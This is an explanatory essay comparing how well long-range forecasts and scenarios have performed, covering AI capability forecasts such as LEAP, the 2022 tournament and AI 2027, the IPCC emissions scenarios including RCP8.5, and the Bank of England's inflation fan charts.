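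The groups stayed far apart on what such an acceleration would do. They considered four extreme events, among them a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of global energy use within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when METR asked them to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap didn't close. With only 18 participants, these figures are uncertain. As in the economists' survey, though, people disagreed most about what powerful AI would do once it exists. Scenarios that differ only in the speed of AI progress, like the OECD's four, don't cover that disagreement.

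### Three economies and four worlds

One way to include economic effects in scenarios is to calculate them with a model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, lets the user choose how many tasks AI affects, how widely people adopt it, how much it raises productivity and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. The model then calculates output, wages and unemployment for 2030. In the "modest" economy, US output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. In the "substantial" one, it is 8.3% higher. In the "extreme" one, it is 32% higher and growing at 15% a year, nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed, and workers' share of national income has fallen from 60% to 45%.

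The paper attaches no probabilities to the three economies. Its main advantage over a story is that readers can see which assumptions produce which result and change the ones they doubt. Some economists who read a draft still commented on likelihood. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some thought the extreme economy was closer to a thought experiment than a scenario, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed. The three economies also leave out a lot, including political opposition to data centres, demands to pause AI development and catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

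In August 2026, Anthropic also asked 10,980 US adults for their own assumptions and ran their answers through the model. The median answers produced an economy close to the substantial scenario, and about 10% of respondents held views consistent with the extreme one. That 10% is a share of respondents, so reading it as the probability of an extreme economy would repeat the mistake in the first LEAP report.

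Evidence of which scenario is unfolding may appear late. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of the difference between their scenarios arises after 2027. AI has had little visible effect on overall employment so far, which is consistent with both a modest scenario and the start of an extreme one. A planner would do better to watch the model's inputs, such as how quickly companies adopt AI, than to wait for unemployment figures.

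The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts where they expected the world to be in 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) plots their answers on two axes, how widely the most advanced AI capabilities spread and how well governments manage them, which together define four possible worlds. In its July 2026 summary, CFR reports that 46% of the experts expect a few actors to keep control of the most advanced AI, while 54% expect it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Few chose anything in between. The experts largely agreed about governance, which over 80% expect to be fragmented.

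The plot shows the split on the first axis, which an average would hide. But each point shows only where an expert expects the world to be, not how sure the expert is. CFR suggests that the experts split because one camp expects better AI to keep requiring more data and computing power, while the other expects breakthroughs that make it cheap. Forecasters could turn that difference into a question with a clear answer within a few years, such as how much it will cost in 2028 to train a system as good as the best of 2026.

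### Where the positions part

Few people on any side would object to asking such a question. The disagreement is about how much weight a planner should give the answer, and what to do when the event is too far away to ask about. Defenders of long-range probabilities have to show that a forecast for 2040 is more accurate than a guess, and Tetlock himself doubts that forecasters can predict events more than three to five years ahead. Supporters of classification need examples of officials acting sooner or better because they used a scale of phases.

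The two camps also disagree about how often planners can find a policy that works in every scenario, which would let them do without probabilities. Finally, forecasters complain that classifications can't be proven wrong. In 2050 someone may be able to judge whether 29.9% was a good probability for Futurama, but it is much less clear what would show that five was the wrong number of worlds, or that Aaronson and Barak had drawn the lines between them in the wrong places.

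## How accurate long-range probabilities have been

Few people have checked forecasts made ten or more years ahead, partly because many old forecasts are too vague to score. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of such forecasts, but reports in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that the results were hard to learn from. The clearest evidence outside AI comes from world politics. In the 1980s and 1990s, Tetlock asked specialists for numerical forecasts and later compared them with events.

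### Bombs and borders

Over about twenty years, Tetlock collected probabilities from specialists, mostly for political and economic events one, three or five years away. The specialists had trouble beating both well-informed people from other fields and the simple rule of predicting that leaders, policies and economic indicators would change at their usual rate. Some reviewers concluded that experts forecast no better than dart-throwing chimps. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reply that the study never showed this. Accuracy did fall as events got further away, but the study provided no direct evidence on forecasts more than five years ahead.

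The 2023 paper provides some evidence about long-range accuracy, from a few questions Tetlock had asked about the more distant future. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same, and also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Fifteen of these forecasters counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation and nine as specialists in borders. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points.

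Tetlock and his co-authors compared the forecasts with two baselines. One gives every change a probability of zero. The other gives every change the frequency with which such changes went on to happen, such as 12% for nuclear weapons over 25 years. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so the second baseline is hard to beat. These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

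| Forecaster | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No change" | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Both groups beat both baselines, even at 25 years. The proliferation specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the nuclear changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists did no better than other forecasters. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a published comment from 2023, suggests that nuclear proliferation is technical enough that a newspaper reader would miss important clues, which may be less true of border disputes.

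This is evidence that a 25-year probability can be informative, but Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that forecasters had a fair chance of predicting. Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, also says that most of the questions were probably easy.

In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, against 18% for the others, and so scored better when no war came. A single nuclear war would have reversed the ranking. We can't tell from the absence of one whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky.

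Many forecasters also raised their probabilities too little as the period grew longer. Someone who sees a 10% chance of an event in the next five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give it a 41% chance over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more gave a lower 25-year forecast than this rule implies. The same calculation applies to forecasts about AI, a field that changes much faster than national borders.

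### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, is best known for the gap between AI experts and superforecasters on human extinction. Its 169 participants also answered questions with nearer dates, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

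| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A forecast of 2.3% for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. Forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies, though. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

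Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that kept to their trend, which favoured these rules. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend. On questions like these, a planner with a good trend line might therefore gain little from asking a forecaster.

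The experts predicted faster AI progress than the superforecasters did, and they were more accurate. But the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so the experts' better record gives little reason to think they are also more accurate about extinction. Forecasters who correctly predict how fast AI improves may still be wrong about what very capable AI would do.

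### LEAP's forecasts meet 2026

The institute's expert panel, LEAP, began in June 2025, when AI systems were already much better than in 2022, but its forecasters still underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared many forecasts with results. The table combines his figures with forecasts from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

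| Quantity | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, by 2030 | 75% (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

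FrontierMath is a set of math problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to score 90% or more by 2030, and AI did so about four years early. Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026. This was well above the panel's average forecast, but AI reached 53% a year before that date.

The time-horizon forecast is more awkward for the panel because it looked only eight months ahead. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast 6 hours for the end of the year and in October thought that forecast looked about right.

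Forecasters did better in a survey about 2025. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% forecast against a result of 72.6%), and on the security test Cybench (62% against 82%). In the same kind of survey, the forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was too high (88% against 81%). Forecasters also expected the public to pay more attention to AI than it did, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

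Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. They deserve some credit, since someone who knew only how quickly AI would master mathematics might well have predicted upheaval in the job market. But a forecaster who assumed the economy would continue as before would also have been right, so the result doesn't show much skill.

Todd gives two reasons for having predicted progress that was too slow. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, and nobody knew whether it would continue at the new pace or return to the old one. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the two, but progress continued at the faster pace. The mistake was about which trend AI was following, and averaging the two obscured this. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that when a score is low, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10%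 to 20%. A forecaster who adds two points a year instead of doubling the score will soon be far too low.

### A prize problem solved early

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. When LEAP began, mathematicians had solved only one. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median forecast for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Todd reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In November, AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

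The event has happened, so these forecasts now have Brier scores:

- 81%: (0.81 − 1)² = 0.04
- 60%: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16
- 30%: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

The most confident experts got the best scores and might have been the best forecasters, but this question could not have shown otherwise in 2026. A question about whether something will happen "by 2040" can resolve before the end of that year only as a yes, so every early resolution favours whoever gave the highest probability.

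Suppose forecasters answer ten unrelated questions of this kind, and each gives the same probability to all ten. One of the events happens in 2026, and six have happened by the end of 2040.

| Probability given to every question | Average score in 2026 (one resolved) | Average score after 2040 (all resolved) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| 81% | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.33 |

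The forecaster who said 99% has the best score in 2026 but the worst by the end. The forecaster who said 60% was right about the overall frequency, but the scores take 14 years to show it.

Questions with short deadlines are a fairer test of accuracy. On Metaculus, clearthis and Caracoa asked a question on nearly the same subject: *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems before July 2025?* The community of 73 forecasters gave it a 1% chance. AI had solved none by then, so the sceptics were more accurate. The community's forecast has a squared error of 0.0001, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 30%.

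If the chance is the same every year, the LEAP experts' 60% by the end of 2040 implies about 6% a year, or about 8% by the end of 2026. An 8% forecast for something that happens scores 0.85. Experts who expected AI to improve steadily would have given an even lower probability for the first two years. The score of 0.16 therefore doesn't measure how much the date surprised them. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027 and calls that estimate "woefully off".

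The same bias affects the forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, though less severely. The best score on a test can only rise, so people can see in July that a year-end forecast was too low, but can't see that one was too high until January. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra also checked early, scoring ten predictions for the year with five months left.

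Scoring forecasts before their deadlines can't explain all the misses. The surveys about the end of 2025 had reached their deadline, and they still contain more large underestimates of AI than overestimates. Early scoring also doesn't explain why AI in 2026 passed the median FrontierMath forecast for 2030. A fair record would include forecasts whose deadlines have passed without the predicted event, which journalists and forecasters are least likely to revisit.

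### How *AI 2027* has fared

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* on April 3, 2025. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over all of its coding and then improve to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario doesn't attach a probability to each event, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it, but it contains enough dates and numbers to compare its pace with reality.

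The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, the graders calculated the speed of actual progress as a percentage of the speed in the scenario. Their overall figure was about 65%, which the AI Futures Project raised to between 70% and 90% in August 2026.

Some predictions were too high and others too low. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Todd notes that Anthropic's was around $65 billion by September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario. The Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in the scenario's mid-2026, but it had not done so in reality, and the American companies were much closer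 together than OpenBrain and its rivals.

The grade depends on several choices. Seven of the fifteen predictions in the first grading concerned computing power. The graders averaged within categories first to stop these from dominating, but a plain average of all fifteen gives 75%, and the median is 84%. For METR's 80% time horizon, progress was 66% as fast as in the authors' original graph, which contained an error, and 104% as fast as in a corrected version. Mowshowitz, who looked only at AI research, found it several months ahead of the scenario. The authors also have an interest in a good grade, though they published their figures so that others could redo the calculations.

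Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* to mean that AGI was more likely than not to arrive by 2027. That year was the forecast's mode, the single most likely year. The median, the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, was later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 47% over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030. The median is later than the mode because AGI can't arrive much earlier than 2027 but could arrive decades later.

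*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) explains that Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started writing the scenario. By publication, his median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers later compared the scenario's most likely year with newer medians, which made the forecasters seem to have changed their minds more than they had. Kokotajlo's median did move to the end of 2030 by January 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that his median for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

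Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. His praise is fair for 2025 and 2026, which the scenario predicted more accurately than the medians of most expert panels did. This early accuracy is weak evidence that its later prediction of superintelligence is right, because a scenario can be right about revenue and coding agents but wrong about what they lead to.

### What the lopsided errors mean

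People who distrust long-range probabilities can point out that most of the misses on AI are in the same direction. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023), which is too small for bad luck to be a plausible explanation.

But the four results were closely related. Faster AI progress raises scores on every test at once, and if progress had stalled in 2023, the forecasts would have been too high on every test. If all four results depended entirely on the pace of progress, the chance of all four happening, by the superforecasters' estimates, could be as high as 2.3%. That is still a bad miss, but good forecasters have a few of those. A dozen AI benchmarks may therefore be little better than one or two for judging a forecaster. Sarma and colleagues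 conclude that the field still lacks enough resolved forecasts to measure calibration.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which is harder to excuse than a single miss. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that forecasters had underestimated AI on all three benchmarks in the tournament, and in spring 2026 LEAP's median experts and superforecasters again underestimated the time horizon. Large surveys of AI researchers show the same lag. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. A forecaster who expects to bring a date forward next year should bring it forward now, so if a group's dates keep moving the same way, its members have probably been reacting to evidence too slowly.

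This is a serious fault in the forecasts, but we know about it only because forecasters wrote down numbers. Some of them have used their scores to improve. Todd had corrected both mistakes described above by the end of 2025 and reports better forecasts since. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of Anthropic's forecast coming true at about 6%, but still gives the company some credit for making a forecast that people can check.

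Planners can also make corrections, but only to some forecasts. They have good reason to expect AI to pass tests sooner than a typical panel predicts, but not to bring forward forecasts of economic upheaval, which have been about right, or the dates that company leaders announce, which Todd found a little too early. AGI forecasts fall between these cases. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the likely year if so. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms most professionals in every desk-based occupation at no more than five times the cost. Past errors on mathematics tests suggest that 2050 is too late, but they don't show how many years too late it is.

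More results from the 2022 tournament will arrive in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the superforecasters will get a logarithmic score of 4.6 and the experts 2.4, where lower is better. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will score better by less than a tenth of a point.

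## What happened to climate scenarios that came without likelihoods

Nobody can score scenarios that came without probabilities, but after enough years we can see how people used them. The longest record comes from climate policy. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to say which were more likely.

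### The exchange in *Nature*

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* began with four families of stories about population, economic growth and technology, and used six computer models to turn them into 40 emissions scenarios. In 2100, the world emits about 19 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) in a scenario called B1 and about 110 billion in one called A2. The report warned that none of the scenarios was a best guess or an average. It explained that emissions depend on so many poorly understood forces that predicting them accurately is "virtually impossible".

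The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that decision-makers would assign probabilities to the scenarios anyway, and would do it worse than the experts. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises the reason: experts can use established techniques to control the biases in their judgements, and most decision-makers can't.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Nature* that emissions are a different kind of unknown from the climate's response to them. Scientists can measure a natural process repeatedly and work out how often each result occurs, but nobody can do that for choices governments and consumers haven't made yet, especially when people may choose differently after reading the scenarios.

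Nakicenovic later co-wrote a fuller version of this argument, *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004), which warns that officials tend to believe whichever expert probabilities suit their own values. They propose starting from a policy, using a computer to search thousands of possible futures for those in which it fails, and then asking how likely those futures would have to be before another policy was better. Officials still have to judge whether the futures are that likely, so the method postpones and narrows the question of likelihood but doesn't remove it.

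The two sides were partly thinking of different readers. An engineer designing a harbour can't affect global emissions, so future climate policy is one more uncertainty for her, and a probability that accounts for it is useful. A government deciding whether to cut emissions is in a different position. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report for the US Climate Change Science Program, points out that it would be circular to leave out high-emissions futures because governments will probably act, and then use the milder futures that remain to conclude that governments don't need to act. The IPCC wrote one set of scenarios for both readers.

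### Users supply their own odds

Users soon assigned their own probabilities to the scenarios, as Schneider had predicted. In July 2001 Wigley and Raper (2001) published a probability range for future warming in *Science*. They needed a weight for each emissions scenario, but the IPCC had given none, so they treated 35 scenarios as equally likely. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, many others did the same or spread the probability evenly over the whole range. The scenario writers had called their six main scenarios "equally sound" but denied that this meant equally likely.

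Equal weighting is less neutral than it looks, because the result depends on how the writers happened to divide up the futures. Three of the six main scenarios belong to one family, A1, which combines rapid growth with different sources of energy. Weighting the six scenarios equally gives that family a 50% chance, while weighting the four families equally gives it 25%.

Emissions since 2000 reveal little about which scenario was closest, because the scenarios diverge late, as the growth regimes for AI do. For 2020, the six main scenarios ranged from about 33 to 44 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels and industry. Actual emissions in 2019, the last year before the pandemic, were about 37 billion tonnes, which is within that range. The highest scenario for 2020 was only a third above the lowest, but by 2100 A2 is nearly six times as high as B1.

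### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Around 2011 climate researchers replaced these scenarios with four "pathways". The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre of the Earth's surface that it would cause by 2100. It assumed that coal use would expand dramatically. Researchers developed it as a high-emissions scenario, but the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that scientists and journalists widely described it as business as usual. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, found that a sizeable share of recent studies of climate damage focused on RCP8.5.

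The label matters because people measure a policy's benefit against what would happen without it. Later estimates put warming by 2100 at about 4.6°C under RCP8.5's close successor SSP5-8.5, 2.9°C under the policies in force in 2025, and 1.8°C under strong emissions cuts. Strong cuts therefore appear to prevent 2.8°C of warming when compared with SSP5-8.5, but only 1.1°C when compared with the 2025 policies.

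In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. According to Scientific American, one of their worries was that this practice made the goals of the Paris climate agreement look harder to reach than they were.

The climate scientist Michael Mann answered the critics the same day with a post titled *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. Later in 2020, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy pointed out that the world's total CO2 emissions since 2005 were within 1% of RCP8.5's. Their figure was correct, but the pathways had hardly begun to separate by then, so a close match over 15 years was weak evidence about coal use in 2080.

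A better defence treats the pathway as a stress test. Someone designing a dam or a nuclear power station needs to know what would happen in a very hot world, even if it is unlikely, because failure would do so much harm. The world could also get that hot with lower emissions than RCP8.5's if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, estimates that under current policies there is about a 3% chance of 4°C of warming by 2100 and a 25% chance by 2150. *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (Lawrence 2020), a reply from researchers who work on deep uncertainty, rejects both remedies as a basis for assessing climate risk.

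The stress-test defence justifies running RCP8.5 through climate models, but not using the results as the expected damage from doing nothing, the practice Hausfather and Peters had criticised. A reader who knew only that RCP8.5 was plausible couldn't tell which use was legitimate.

### Odds for emissions paths

Some researchers did estimate how likely the RCP8.5 pathway was. Capellán-Pérez and colleagues (2016) accounted for uncertainty about how much coal, oil and gas can be extracted, and put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by 2100 at 12% if governments adopted no new climate policies. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) focused on uncertainty about economic growth, and put the chance that greenhouse-gas concentrations would exceed those in RCP8.5 at more than 35%.

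One estimate is about three times the other, largely because each team studied a different source of uncertainty. Both now look too high. Neither team concentrated on the falling cost of renewable energy, one of the main reasons climate modellers have since dropped the pathway. Grübler and Nakicenovic could fairly say that such errors come from putting numbers on human choices. But even the higher estimate, 35%, meant that the world would probably stay below RCP8.5, so either figure would have corrected the worst misreading.

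Liu and Raftery (2021) estimated that, on current trends, the world had a 5% chance of staying below 2°C of warming. If every country kept its promised cuts for 2030 and continued at the same rate afterwards, the chance rose to 26%. Because policy choices changed the chance fivefold, the two conditional forecasts are far more useful to a government than a single average would be. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, had recommended work on combining scenarios with probabilities, but concluded that it was still unclear whether probabilities help.

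Climate scientists already attach probabilities to the warming that follows from a given emissions path, but not to the paths themselves, and this gap can matter a great deal. Hausfather puts the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 at about 25% under current policies and 60% if governments abandon them and emissions are high. A planner who considers only those two futures would put the overall chance at 42.5% if she thinks them equally likely, but at 28.5% if she gives the high path 10%. An expensive sea wall might be worth building in the first case but not in the second.

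### The scenarios for the next assessment

An international group of modellers has designed seven scenarios for the IPCC's next assessment. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, write that emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewables, climate policies and recent emissions. Their own highest scenario assumes that governments roll back climate policy and that clean energy stops getting cheaper so quickly. Hausfather ran the highest scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model:

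| Highest scenario | IPCC assessment | Median warming by 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2001 and 2007 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.1°C |
| RCP8.5 | 2013 | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2021 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High | Next | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |

SSP5-8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming than current policies, and Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of that gap to success in reducing emissions. The other 1°C exists because the old scenario was never a likely outcome. The modellers also dropped the lowest of the old scenarios, because emissions did not start to fall rapidly in 2020 as it assumed.

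Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities. They acknowledge three recent attempts at probabilistic emissions projections, including Liu and Raftery's, but say these rest on methods and judgements that many of their colleagues don't share. They leave likelihood to later research.

However, they say more about likelihood than the IPCC did in 2000. They define a plausible scenario as one whose likelihood is not negligible, and they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between, which amounts to a rough ranking. They also warn against treating the medium scenario, which extends current policies to 2100, as the most likely. Readers will probably do so anyway, because it is the closest in the set to business as usual.

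The retirement of RCP8.5 caused a new misunderstanding. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, quotes a post in which President Trump wrote that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had never forecast that the world would follow RCP8.5, but that was hard to explain because researchers had called the scenario business as usual for a decade and there was no published probability for it. If the modellers had given it a 10% chance in 2011, few people would have been surprised when it didn't come true.

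### Who was right

The record supports Schneider on the main practical question, because users did supply their own probabilities. They first treated all the scenarios as equally likely, and later treated an extreme one as normal. The second mistake lasted more than a decade and affected a large body of research. The IPCC had plainly warned in 2000 that no scenario was a best guess, but readers of the next set adopted one as their best guess anyway.

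Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that probabilities for human choices would be unreliable, as the estimates of 12% and 35% show, but they were wrong to think that leaving the numbers out was safer. The name "RCP8.5" refers only to a level of radiative forcing, in watts per square metre. The experiment by Wintle and colleagues suggests that printing a probability beside the name would have helped. Readers might still have ignored it, since nobody issued the same scenarios with probabilities for comparison.

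*Global-Change Scenarios* finds the case for adding probabilities strongest when a scenario's main output is one quantity that many different people will use, and weakest for detailed stories written for a few readers who can question the writers. The IPCC began its scenarios with stories, but most users took only the emissions figures. Probabilities for ranges of emissions would have served those users well, even if it made no sense to assign probabilities to the stories.

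### From emissions to AI

AI planners will probably misread scenarios in the same ways. The OECD's "Progress Continues" is the obvious candidate for "business as usual", and readers may mistake it for a forecast of the most likely future, much as many misread the title of *AI 2027*.

Estimating the odds is harder for AI than for climate, though. Given an emissions path, climate scientists can use tested physics to estimate a range of warming. AI forecasters have no comparable way to work out what a given level of capability would do to the economy, so they have to guess both how capable AI will become and what effects it will have. Researchers can also estimate CO2 emissions every year in tonnes, whereas the time horizons of the best AI systems are becoming hard to measure.

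Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about human choices is also stronger for AI. *Global-Change Scenarios* doubts that scenarios could change global emissions much, because no single reader controls those emissions. But a handful of companies and governments largely set the pace of AI development, and their leaders read AI scenarios. If a scenario frightens those leaders into slowing down, a forecast of rapid progress may turn out wrong. Forecasts conditional on what those companies and governments do would be less exposed to this problem.

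AI scenarios also go out of date much sooner than climate scenarios. RCP8.5 was in use for about 15 years before modellers declared such emissions implausible, whereas the UK government replaced its first AI scenarios in less than three. A bad label therefore has less time to do harm, but critics also have less time to correct it before officials commit money. The mistake may also be in the opposite direction. Climate researchers gave too much attention to a future with too much coal, while AI forecasters have mostly expected too little progress, so the slowest AI scenario may be the one to watch for signs of implausibility.

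The OECD could apply the lesson of the climate scenarios by having a panel assign probabilities to ranges of the doubling time of AI task length, rather than to whole scenarios. The ranges could be, for example, below five months, from five to nine months, and above nine months. These cover every possible value without overlapping, and the panel could revise the probabilities every few months for as long as METR can measure the tasks.

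## The Bank of England's move from probability charts to scenarios

For more than 25 years the Bank of England published probabilities for ranges of a single quantity, which the climate modellers declined to do. The nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) set interest rates to keep UK inflation at 2%. In February 1996 the Bank began drawing its inflation forecasts as a fan chart, which has a line for the most likely path and coloured bands that widen on either side of it. Each band represents a stated probability. In later versions the Bank expected inflation to fall within the bands 90 times out of 100.

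The Bank has since moved towards scenarios, and in April 2026 it published three of them with no central forecast at all.

### How the bands did

Anyone can check a fan chart by counting how often inflation lands outside its bands, which should be about 10% of the time if the bands are right. David Aikman, a former Bank economist, recalls that the Bank used to run this kind of check routinely. His account appears in Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of 28 responses to an outside review of the Bank's forecasting.

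The check is weaker than it seems because one shock can push inflation outside the bands for many quarters in a row. The 28 years from 1996 to 2024 contain only 14 separate two-year periods. Even if the bands were exactly right and the periods independent, three or more of 14 two-year forecasts would miss 16% of the time, so a few misses aren't enough to show that the bands are wrong.

The bands have been criticised as both too wide and too narrow. In the early 2000s the econometrician Ken Wallis criticised the inflation fan as biased and too wide. Then the financial crisis produced outcomes that the charts had shown as fairly improbable. Kate Barker, who sat on the MPC from 2001 to 2010, explains that the Bank based the width of the fan roughly on its forecast errors over the previous ten years. The fan was therefore wider after a turbulent decade than after a calm one, whatever lay ahead.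 The MPC used its judgement to widen the bands during the crisis, but Barker recalls that it never seemed the right moment to say that members had become less uncertain.

The worst forecast error came after the pandemic. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021 and far outside the bands. In its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), the Bank attributes about half of that error to energy prices, which rose steeply when Russia invaded Ukraine, and most of the rest to other global factors. These shocks don't fully explain why the Bank's medium-term inflation forecasts were repeatedly too low after 2022.

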